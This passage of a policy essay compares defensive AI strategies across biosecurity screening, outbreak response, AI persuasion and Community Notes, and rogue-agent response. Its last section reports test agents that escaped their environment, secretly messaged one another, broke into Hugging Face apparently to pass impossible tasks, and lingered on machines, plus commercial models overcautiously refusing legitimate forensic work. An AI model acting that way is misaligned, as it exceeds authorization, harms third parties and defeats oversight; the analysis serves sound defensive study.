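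Hong and colleagues also gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, so their trial measured participants' know-how, not their ability to get materials. Five beginners completed the core tasks with only the internet for help, which is a reason to control materials even if AI adds little.

### Screening orders for DNA

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill as well as information. They therefore favor tracking access to dangerous materials and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Because these defenses are downstream of the AI model, they work the same way whether the attacker used a safeguarded model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

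DNA synthesis companies make genetic material from sequences that customers send them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a common protocol for screening sequences and customers, written by an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. A company compares the order with known dangerous sequences and checks whether the buyer is a real laboratory with a plausible reason to want the material.

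Membership in the consortium is voluntary. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* that most but not all commercial providers have joined and thereby committed to screening. A company that has committed to screening may still miss a bad order. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

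AI could help screeners catch threats that the lists miss. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that screening against lists is uneven across the industry and will probably miss AI-generated agents over time. It recommends a standardized system in which AI helps judge what a sequence would do, even if the sequence isn't on any list. Kapoor and Narayanan propose something similar for new compounds. They also want trusted experts to use AI to try to get past the controls, so that defenders find the gaps first. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute says AI can improve the detection of dangerous sequences, but not by how much.

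The false alarm rate matters because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose providers receive a million orders, of which ten are dangerous, and a program catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 harmless orders along with about ten dangerous ones. People then have to review about 1,000 orders for each dangerous one, and a company that loses money on every review will be tempted to rush. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would reduce the number of harmless orders flagged to about 1,000. For a company deciding whether to screen at all, that reduction may matter more than a slightly better catch rate. CSIS argues that sorting orders into tiers of risk would improve security and lower the burden on industry.

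The US government has mostly promoted screening through research funding. Its 2010 guidance and the 2023 update were not binding. In 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) set requirements for federally funded research in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A revision that September let providers skip customer checks for flagged sequences that pose no known risk, which should prevent some unnecessary reviews.

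The AI Action Plan of July 2025 continues this approach. Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says the plan would require every institution with federal research money to use providers that screen sequences and verify customers. The plan also calls for ways to enforce this rule. Both measures are close to what Kapoor and Narayanan want.

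Screening rules tied to research grants don't cover private buyers without grants. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raised this problem in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). It urged Congress to support screening beyond federally funded settings and asked for independent checks of how well each provider screens. President Trump had already ordered officials to prepare legislative proposals within 180 days. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes one bill, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, that would make screening mandatory and require federal agencies to buy only from verified providers.

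In January 2026 Amodei wrote that there was still no federal requirement for providers to screen. He supports one as a supplement to safeguards on AI models, not a replacement. Even a complete American law would not cover foreign suppliers. The *Public Comment Response to RFI* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, notes that companies in many countries sell synthetic DNA and asks the United States to lead an international effort.

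Screening is nevertheless one of the more practical defenses in any of the plans. It is run by known companies that already handle every order and can refuse a sale without anyone's permission. Its largest weakness at present is that a cautious company's refusal achieves little if the buyer can go to a careless one. Better AI wouldn't fix this, but a law covering every provider would fix much of it, at least within one country.

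### Detecting an outbreak

Buterin's January 2025 essay opens with an imagined pandemic in 2042, which is his fullest picture of the later stages. In the story, wastewater monitoring and public analysis of social media caught the two previous threats so early that they never became pandemics. This time, prediction markets give a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases. One day after scientists identified the virus's sequence, a software update already lets people's pocket air testers detect it from a single breath or from 15 minutes of indoor air.

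Most people take no action yet and rely on filtered, well-ventilated buildings. An AI assistant recommends safer restaurants using readings from many thousands of devices, and cryptographic methods let people contribute those readings without exposing their private data. Vaccine instructions that any modern medical facility can follow should be available within weeks. Two months later the disease has disappeared. Simulations suggest it might have been five times worse than Covid if it had arrived twenty years earlier.

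AI plays a modest part in preventing and limiting biological attacks, but it could do more in detecting them. PCR, the standard laboratory test during Covid, copies a sequence the tester already knows, so it can't reveal an unknown virus. To find one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and pick out whatever is unfamiliar. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, counts this kind of rapid sequencing among the technologies that would make a silent attack hard to carry out. Defender AI is well suited to sorting a few suspicious sequences from a huge number of harmless ones, though someone still has to collect the samples and run the machines.

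The value of speed is easy to estimate. If each infected person infects three others over five days, the number of new infections grows 27-fold in 15 days. A monitoring station that catches the outbreak 15 days earlier leaves responders with about 4 percent as many new infections to deal with. A program that saves one day of analysis reduces the number by about a fifth, but only in cities that collect samples.

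Someone must then believe the warning and act on it. Faster analysis alone wouldn't have ended the World Health Organization's delay over airborne Covid. Buterin proposes publishing the data so that many people can analyze it. This protects against one stubborn agency, but it could also produce more false alarms. The people in his 2042 story are used to hearing about potential pandemics that never happen. He doesn't estimate how often his network would raise a false alarm or miss a real outbreak.

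Kapoor and Narayanan include early warning systems among the policies that would help however AI develops, and expect government to build them. Amodei also supports monitoring for early detection. The plans differ little here, except on who should run the system and who should see its data.

### Slowing the spread

The reproduction number is the average number of people that one infected person infects. An outbreak grows when the number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Defenders can therefore contain an outbreak without blocking every infection, if they combine enough partial measures to bring the number below 1 and keep it there.

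In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin estimates that a set of such measures could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. He suggests a fourfold cut from cleaner air (through filters, ventilation and disinfecting ultraviolet light), a threefold cut from tests that let infected people isolate immediately, and a 1.5-fold cut from treatments that strengthen the airways' immune defenses. Together, these would reduce spread by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

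These are rough guesses, and Buterin calls his arguments speculative. Measles is a demanding test because textbooks usually put its reproduction number at 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would be just enough to stop it, but a tenfold cut would leave the number between 1.2 and 1.8. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure reduces the transmission left by the others by its full factor. But filters in the office don't stop a person who isolates at home from infecting their family.

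A smaller example shows how the outcome depends on how many people take part. Suppose a disease has a reproduction number of 3, and air filtering cuts this by 40 percent, to 1.8. Suppose also that people who wear masks when a tester detects the virus and stay home when they test positive cause 80 percent fewer infections than they otherwise would. If 60 percent of the population takes these precautions, as in Buterin's story, the reproduction number falls by another 48 percent, to 0.94, and the outbreak shrinks. If only 40 percent does, the number falls to 1.22 and the outbreak keeps growing.

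| Share of people who follow the measures | Effectiveness of the measures | Reproduction number | New infections in the tenth round, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.94 | about 520 |
| 40% | 80% | 1.22 | about 7,500 |
| 40% | 100% | 1.08 | about 2,200 |

The last row matters most for judging Defender AI because it shows that with 40 percent of people taking part, the outbreak would still grow even if better technology made the measures perfect. At the original 80 percent effectiveness, about 56 percent of people would have to take part to hold the number at 1. The example also assumes that participants are spread evenly through the population. If people who ignore the measures mostly meet one another, the disease can keep circulating among them even if the population average looks safe.

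Buterin has good reasons to care about voluntary participation. He thinks coercive distancing and vaccine mandates during Covid caused a political backlash that may last for decades, so he can't rely on ordering 60 percent of people to comply. His devices would make cooperating much easier, because people could wear a mask only when a tester beeps to warn that the virus is in the room, rather than everywhere. That might well raise participation, but he assumes the 60 percent figure in his story.

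Clean air avoids part of the problem because it protects people even if they do nothing themselves. If Buterin's fourfold cut applied everywhere, a reproduction number of 3 would fall to 0.75 without masks. But building owners would have to take part. If only half of the infections would have happened in places with such air, the number would fall only to about 1.9. A building code could require filters in offices and schools, but homes would be harder to reach, and owners would be paying for equipment that mostly benefits other people. AI won't settle who should pay, though it may help to design cheaper filters or show where they would do the most good.

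Buterin names conditions for his defenses to work in a world with hostile superintelligent AI. Local authorities must run physical security independently of that AI, the AI must be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and people must still want to protect themselves. The last condition also applies to ordinary attackers, since a persuasive campaign against testers or masks could leave too few people using them for the defense to work.

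### Producing vaccines and treatments

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that biology favors attackers mainly because a pathogen can spread while researchers are still working on a cure. They add that many viruses still have no cure. They compare the hope of a complete defense to the Strategic Defense Initiative, an expensive American program of the 1980s that aimed to intercept nuclear missiles but never produced an impermeable shield.

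Amodei largely agrees. He wants investment in air purification, protective equipment and vaccines that developers can quickly adapt to a new virus, and he says Anthropic would like to work on these with drug companies. But he expects only limited results for now, because officials would have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across large populations extremely quickly to prevent much of the damage. He says future technology, partly developed with AI, could still shift the balance toward defense.

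The argument about cures is convincing, and Buterin's story doesn't contradict it. He attributes the end of the 2042 pandemic to filtering, masks and isolation, not to the vaccine. So the disagreement is about whether measures that work against many diseases can contain an outbreak until a specific cure arrives. Filters that are already in place avoid the delay of developing a vaccine for a new airborne virus.

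The missile comparison is also weaker than it looks, because one warhead that gets through destroys a city, while a contagious disease can die out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. A defense with many gaps can therefore prevent a pandemic, though it can't save the first victims. It would help much less against an agent that doesn't travel through the air or spread between people. Buterin also says his biological arguments don't cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Amodei fears that natural defenses might be unable to break such organisms down.

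Open vaccine instructions could shorten an important delay by letting a country make its own doses instead of waiting for a foreign company to supply them. Local facilities would still need ingredients, trained staff and a way to check that each batch is safe. AI can help scientists design a vaccine, but it can't make the body respond faster in a clinical trial, and people must still agree to be vaccinated.

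The ban on publishing expert-level virology models could also complicate Buterin's plan, which depends on many independent groups being able to do work such as designing vaccines. A model with enough knowledge of viruses to be dangerous is probably useful for that work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that such groups pass an AI company's checks before using such a model. A university laboratory could probably do this before an emergency, but a small clinic that applied during one might wait for approval while the disease spread.

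## Protecting public information from AI-driven manipulation

People can usually agree that a computer has been hacked or that a virus is spreading, but they agree much less often about who is manipulating public debate. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* divides digital defense by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where they can, such as someone emptying a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, and information defense covers cases where they may not, such as a dispute over whether a post is misleading. He thinks information defense has to be more collective because it depends on a large group of people to work out what is true.

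Defenders have to spot coordinated influence operations, in which one organizer poses as many independent people. They also have to help readers check claims and keep a society's ways of reaching shared judgments working when someone tries to rig them. AI could help with all of this, but manipulators can use it too, and it is very good at persuading people.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

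The AI models moved opinions about 13 points further than the control chat did. They beat every group of human persuaders, even though the best humans could win up to £1,000. One group consisted of debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved over the control chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
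|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed worked much better than coaching, and the AI then only tied with the coached debaters.

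Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, which was about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up. So a defense that relies on people to catch falsehoods during the conversation will probably fail.

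In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also found no detectable effect on donations about four and a half months after the donation experiment. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

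The participants were also paid, whereas a real manipulator has to get people's attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how strongly it persuades each of them. Defenders may therefore gain more by limiting a manipulator's reach than by answering the manipulator's arguments.

### Finding and preventing fake crowds

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI can help content moderators identify coordinated influence operations. They give the idea only one sentence and no error rates, but it fits their broader argument. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Moderators at a social network can see more of the pattern, such as hundreds of accounts that opened in the same week and promote the same links.

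Someone running fake accounts who once pasted the same text into all of them can now have a language model write each post differently, so investigators have to rely less on matching text and more on timing, account histories and payments. They also have to avoid mistaking real activists, who coordinate too, for fake accounts.

Buterin favors using zero-knowledge proofs to make fake crowds harder to create. These proofs are a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, a passport holder could prove to a social network that they are a unique citizen of some country without revealing which citizen. The network could then limit each person to one account and still let people post anonymously. Thousands of people have used a simpler version, an application called Zupass, to prove that they held tickets to an Ethereum conference.

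The method would make it more expensive to fake a crowd of accounts, but some attackers could still pay. If people rented out their verified accounts for $5 a month, 10,000 accounts would cost $50,000 a month, which might deter a small-time fraudster but not a government. A hostile government might not have to pay at all, because it could issue passports to invented citizens. The proof also shows only that a real person is behind an account, not that the person wrote the posts. The method would still be useful against cheap mass manipulation, the type AI makes easiest.

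### Checking claims with Community Notes

Buterin's favorite tool for checking claims is Community Notes, which lets volunteers on X propose short corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the proposals, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. According to the summary of a talk by Baxter (2024), in *Community Notes*, the system uses this rule to aim for credible neutrality, meaning that people on every side can see it doesn't favor anyone.

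The core of the published algorithm attributes each rating to four factors: the average rating across the system, how generous the rater usually is, how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant, and how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. Only the last factor counts toward showing the note. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, without asking about anyone's politics.

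Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 lean the other. Note A is supported by 76 of the 80 but only 2 of the 20, and note B by 52 of the 80 and 13 of the 20. Note A gets more votes, 78 to 65, but the algorithm would favor B because it has the support of 65 percent of each side, while A averages about 53 percent across the two. To get a false note past this rule, an attacker would need accounts that had rated convincingly like members of both sides. But an accurate note may never appear if one side refuses to accept it.

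Community Notes also take time. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* reports that a note typically needs many hours to collect enough votes from people with different perspectives. A note can arrive too late to do much good in an emergency or just before an election.

X now lets developers connect AI systems that draft notes, which it labels as AI-written and puts through the same rating process as human notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a field test of one such system, which published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts from November 2025 to January 2026. The researchers compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts and found that raters across the political spectrum judged the AI's notes more favorably. Because notes submitted at different times can attract different raters, the researchers also compared ratings from people who had rated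 every note on a post, and the AI's notes still scored higher.

This is the best evidence in any of the four areas of d/acc that Defender AI can do a job well outside a test. But the ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones. People who rate notes have more time and can open the sources, so they are probably better at telling the two apart. Still, an AI that learns from ratings will learn to please the raters, and attackers could train an AI to do the same.

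*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes the Community Writer, an AI system that writes notes. Volunteers guide it by shaping its training and inputs. Most of the AI notes that raters found helpful were on posts for which no human had proposed a note, so AI writers extend Community Notes to more posts as well as competing with human writers.

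Every additional note still needs ratings from volunteers. The field test drew on 108,169 ratings, about 37 per note. If AI produced ten times as many notes and the number of raters stayed the same, most notes would wait longer or never get enough ratings. Open-source software maintainers have the same problem with AI-written bug reports.

A delay of a few hours can greatly reduce how many people see a note. Suppose a false post gets half of its eventual views in the first five hours, half of the remainder in the next five, and so on. If a person takes five hours to write a note and raters take another ten to approve it, the note appears for only 12.5 percent of the views. An AI that drafts the note immediately raises this to 25 percent. Cutting the rating time to five hours as well raises it to 50 percent. Since AI has already made drafting fast, the next improvement has to come from faster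 rating, but replacing the raters with AI would give up the human agreement that makes people trust the notes.

People who write Community Notes also need reliable facts to cite, and Platformer reports that the notes often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, including programs that Meta had just stopped funding. This is a reason to add part of Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to Buterin's. Narayanan and Kapoor count protecting the free press as part of resilience and suggest that governments consider funding journalism through taxes on AI companies. They also see a case for regulated bargaining between publishers and AI companies, because publishers are too weak to get fair terms alone. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they consider the decline of the press and the pollution of public information more important than the catastrophic risks, but they say little about how to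 check a false claim while it is spreading.

Community Notes is also less decentralized than Buterin would like. A single company owns it, and Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter's Community Notes* reports his complaint that users can't choose a different algorithm. He has suggested building something similar into web browsers so that it covers the whole internet. Forethought's *Design Sketches* outlines such a system, which would show short cards of context beside questionable claims. AI would help supply the cards, and readers would see only those that a large consensus finds helpful. But raters already struggle to cover one social network, and they would then have to cover the rest of the web too.

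### Using markets and forecasts to keep judgment sound

Notes can correct claims about the past, but the public also argues about what will happen next, and Buterin recommends prediction markets for those arguments. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. If someone pushes the price away from the true probability, better-informed traders can profit by pushing it back.

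That protection works only if enough traders are watching. Buterin acknowledges that most markets attract little trading unless the event is very prominent, and in a quiet market a propagandist could move the price for a few hundred dollars and then publicize it as evidence. He suggests having AIs trade in these markets. This is a promising job for Defender AI because AI traders could watch thousands of small markets that people ignore, and they would lose money when they were wrong. A market on a disputed event would still need an arbiter to decide whether the event happened.

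In their discussion of political stability, Hendrycks and colleagues warn against heavy-handed censorship as well as falsehood, because censorship can destroy trust in institutions. They propose training AI systems to forecast events accurately, even when the answer is unpopular. Testing these systems on many kinds of questions would give each a public track record. If systems from different organizations made similar forecasts, that could help people form a shared understanding of reality. Leaders could also use the systems to estimate how much a particular action would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

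Forecasts are easier to test than most political advice because we can check whether about one in ten of the events a system rates at 10 percent happen. But a good record on thousands of ordinary questions is weaker evidence of accuracy on a question such as whether China will invade Taiwan this decade, an example from the published plans. Systems that learned from similar data could also make the same mistake, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. And people who distrust AI companies may not accept a forecast just because several of those companies agree on it.

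Hendrycks and colleagues would also require AI agents not to state anything they know to be false. They argue that this duty would restrict free speech too much if it applied to people, but less so for AI, and that testers can check an AI for lies more easily than they can check a person. The requirement would help with the chatbots that millions of people consult, but it deliberately excludes strategic omissions, so an AI could still mislead someone by choosing which true claims to present. A propagandist running an altered open-weight model would ignore the requirement.

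### What a national lead would add

National-lead strategies offer the least protection for public information. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its guide to managing AI risks, though it also calls for courts to get better at recognizing fabricated evidence. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* treats AI propaganda mainly as a weapon for governments and proposes forbidding democracies to use it on their own citizens.

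A lead in AI would also come too late to keep the level of persuasion that beat the debaters from propagandists, because those models were commercial products that anyone can already buy. Staying ahead might still give defenders a better fact-checker before propagandists get a better persuader. But nobody in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had an AI fact-checker to consult, and the field test of Community Notes compared AI notes with human ones without testing them against a campaign run by a stronger model, so neither study can show whether defensive tools keep up as persuasion improves. Public notes also can't reach a private conversation with a chatbot. The only checker available there may be the user's own AI assistant, which Buterin hopes will protect people from superhuman persuasion.

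## Detecting and stopping AI agents that act without permission

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions, such as running commands or opening web pages, without asking a person before each one. A rogue agent is one that acts outside what its operator authorized, whether or not anybody meant it to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and they seem to have been looking for a way to get a passing score on the test.

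When AI agents act without permission, defenders must notice the activity, find out whose agents are responsible, cut off the agents' access and computing power, repair the damage, and warn others who may be at risk. Security teams do much the same after a human break-in. Agents can be easier to stop than people, because they can't act once the computers running them shut down. But they are harder to keep up with, because hundreds can work at once, through the night, and share what they find.

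### What the plans expect

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. They think the defenses built against misuse will also work against misbehaving agents. This is reasonable up to a point, since a hospital's network needs the same protection whether a criminal or a faulty program is trying to get in. They would also apply least privilege, a standard security rule that gives each system only the access it needs. They favor regulation for high-stakes uses and cite the circuit breakers that halt stock trading, which regulators extended after automated trading apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. They call deception by AI an engineering problem, one that developers can find and fix like other defects.

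Buterin prefers AI tools that a person directs to agents that act on their own, and he refuses to assume that "good AIs" will be in charge. His plan therefore has no supervising AI to step in when an agent goes wrong. Its closest equivalent to an off switch is the hardware mechanism for cutting the world's computing power, which would also stop a great deal of legitimate work.

Hendrycks and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention. They describe three ways to lose control of AI: society may come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off becomes impractical, someone may release a dangerous agent on purpose, or automated AI research may advance faster than its safeguards. An agent outside human control could copy itself to datacenters around the world and pay for them by stealing cryptocurrency, as North Korea has done. Once one powerful system gets out, they write, "there may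 be no wrestling back control," so a response team would be of little use in their plan.

Among the national-lead strategies, Aschenbrenner's gives AI the largest role. In *Situational Awareness*, he expects the first systems that match human researchers to do much of the research on keeping their successors safe, and he wants AI companies to commit a large share of their computing power to it. He would also isolate and monitor the strongest systems in case that research falls short. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks AI companies to monitor their models in real use, study the models' inner workings for hidden problems, and publish what they find.

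None of these plans describes an AI system that handles all five jobs. The national-lead strategies use AI for monitoring and research, while the other plans rely mostly on people and ordinary security tools.

### Noticing the activity

The Hugging Face break-in is the best test so far of these expectations, because the developer and the victim both published detailed accounts. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research sent people to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

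OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its staff had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response did not learn how much this mattered |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
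| 5 July | An alert after agents overloaded an internal server | Took the server offline, canceled logins, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on the earlier signs. The alert of 27 June is the most troubling. The monitoring tool worked, and responders traced the activity to the right test two weeks before the break-in. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop it, and a better detector would have given them the same warning.

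OpenAI also has AI systems that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, for signs of misbehavior. These monitors covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but they weren't running on the hacking tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but it probably overstates how well they would catch a new kind of misbehavior, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of this exact behavior while studying the incident.

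Hugging Face couldn't read the agents' reasoning and had to work from the traces they left on its machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with spotting the intrusion. A language model separates real warnings from routine noise in the company's security records, and several warnings together revealed the break-in. This is good evidence that Defender AI can help in a real attack, though it comes from the company itself. The agents had already spent a weekend moving through Hugging Face's systems. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that part of the delay was in reaching a person.

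Sometimes a person is the first to notice an agent acting without permission. In an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute that covered 122 test runs, a human maintainer of a software project rejected malicious code. Maintainers routinely review proposed changes, and this works against agents for the same reason it works against people. But a maintainer overwhelmed by AI-written bug reports is more likely to miss malicious code.

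### Working out whose agents they are

Hugging Face could tell that an automated system had attacked it, but not which AI model the system used or who was running it. When it published its notice on 16 July, it thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, and it did not name OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer.

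On 20 July, nine days after OpenAI's agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, the two companies' security teams compared evidence and identified the agents as Hugging Face's attacker. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them, which Willison (2026) calls his favorite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server.

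They were also somewhat lucky. The 19 July alert concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own network, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Without that attack, the company might have taken longer to investigate.

This method depends on the developer being honest. A criminal running an open-weight model will not ask the victim to change its passwords. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, and that confusion over who is responsible could push great powers toward conflict. For four days in July, a company knew that autonomous agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were. A government that believed a rival had sent them might not have waited that long to respond.

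AI was more useful for working out what the agents had done. Hugging Face used AI analysts to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, fuller reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, for which an open-weight model also deciphered most of the agents' scrambled commands.

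Hugging Face used an open-weight model because commercial models rejected its requests. Investigators have to submit large amounts of real attack material, and the commercial models' safety filters couldn't distinguish them from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an emergency. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that teams planning to rely on a commercial model should test it on real malicious files before they need it.

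The episode gives some support to Buterin, who wants defensive tools that people can run without asking permission. It also counts against restricting open-weight models, though a controlled service could solve the problem if it approved investigators quickly. The METR and Redwood team had the same trouble with filters, so OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its hacking filters, which the team calls crucial to its work. The team was already in OpenAI's offices, unlike Hugging Face, which was in the middle of an attack.

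### Cutting off access and computing power

Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used to get in, canceled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The last hostile action it found a record of was on the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face's response may not be the only reason the attack stopped, because many of the agents' test runs had already ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why.

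OpenAI owned the computers the agents ran on, which was a great advantage. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and shut down 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages. The company then blocked the test from running and cut the test machines off from the internet. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July it found one more version still running and shut that down too.

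OpenAI built the model, owned the hardware and had the legal right to shut it down, yet it needed nine days to find the last copy. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' fear of an agent that has copied itself to machines around the world, because no single owner could find and shut down every copy. Such an agent might still be stoppable, since each machine would have an owner who could turn it off. But all the owners would first have to know about the agent, and some might refuse to act. Defenders who tried to turn the machines off for them would need legal authority.

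Under OpenAI's new rule, responders who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the system had rated the 27 June alert that severe, the rule would have changed the outcome, because the people who wanted to continue would have had to show that the alert was false. Thirty minutes also looks quick enough for an attack like July's, in which, by Willison's account, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of machines.

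OpenAI eventually wants AI monitors that can shut down agents in severe cases without waiting for a person. This suits a laboratory, where a mistaken shutdown wastes some computing time, much better than it suits a hospital or a power company. If an agent is managing a ward's medication orders, stopping it suddenly could hurt someone, so the hospital needs staff who can take over the work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills to do such work as they come to rely on AI. Automatic shutdown will therefore be easiest to adopt where people depend least on agents.

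The July incident also offers some support for least privilege. Many of the test agents had used the same login for an internal server, and OpenAI removed it from new work in early July. That wasn't enough, because the agents then found previously unknown flaws in the server. OpenAI now says that defenders should always use several independent controls. This is familiar security advice, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

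They also argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of research matters less. The July attack weakens this argument, because slow adoption gives no protection against an agent that escapes from a test. The model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. No customer had adopted it, and no regulator of hospitals or banks would have had reason to examine it.

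### Repairing the damage and warning others

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

In early July, OpenAI's security team attempted a first repair by rebuilding the server that the agents had been using to pass messages, which wiped the messages. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages on the same server. The research model had gone through training while the earlier message board existed, and rebuilding the server could not change the habits in the model's weights. OpenAI found that behaviors such as unauthorized messaging and probing for hidden files had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

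The tests were also faulty. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of the tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that kept trying had little left to try except cheating. OpenAI is now training its models to recognize a broken task and stop, which addresses the cause more directly than more network security would. It will take a while to find out whether the training works on faults that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

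AI is clearly useful for repairing security weaknesses. OpenAI used its own models to search its infrastructure for them, and it recommends that other organizations have AI agents constantly test their defenses. Such agents also need careful limits, since the July incident began with agents that a company had asked to practice hacking.

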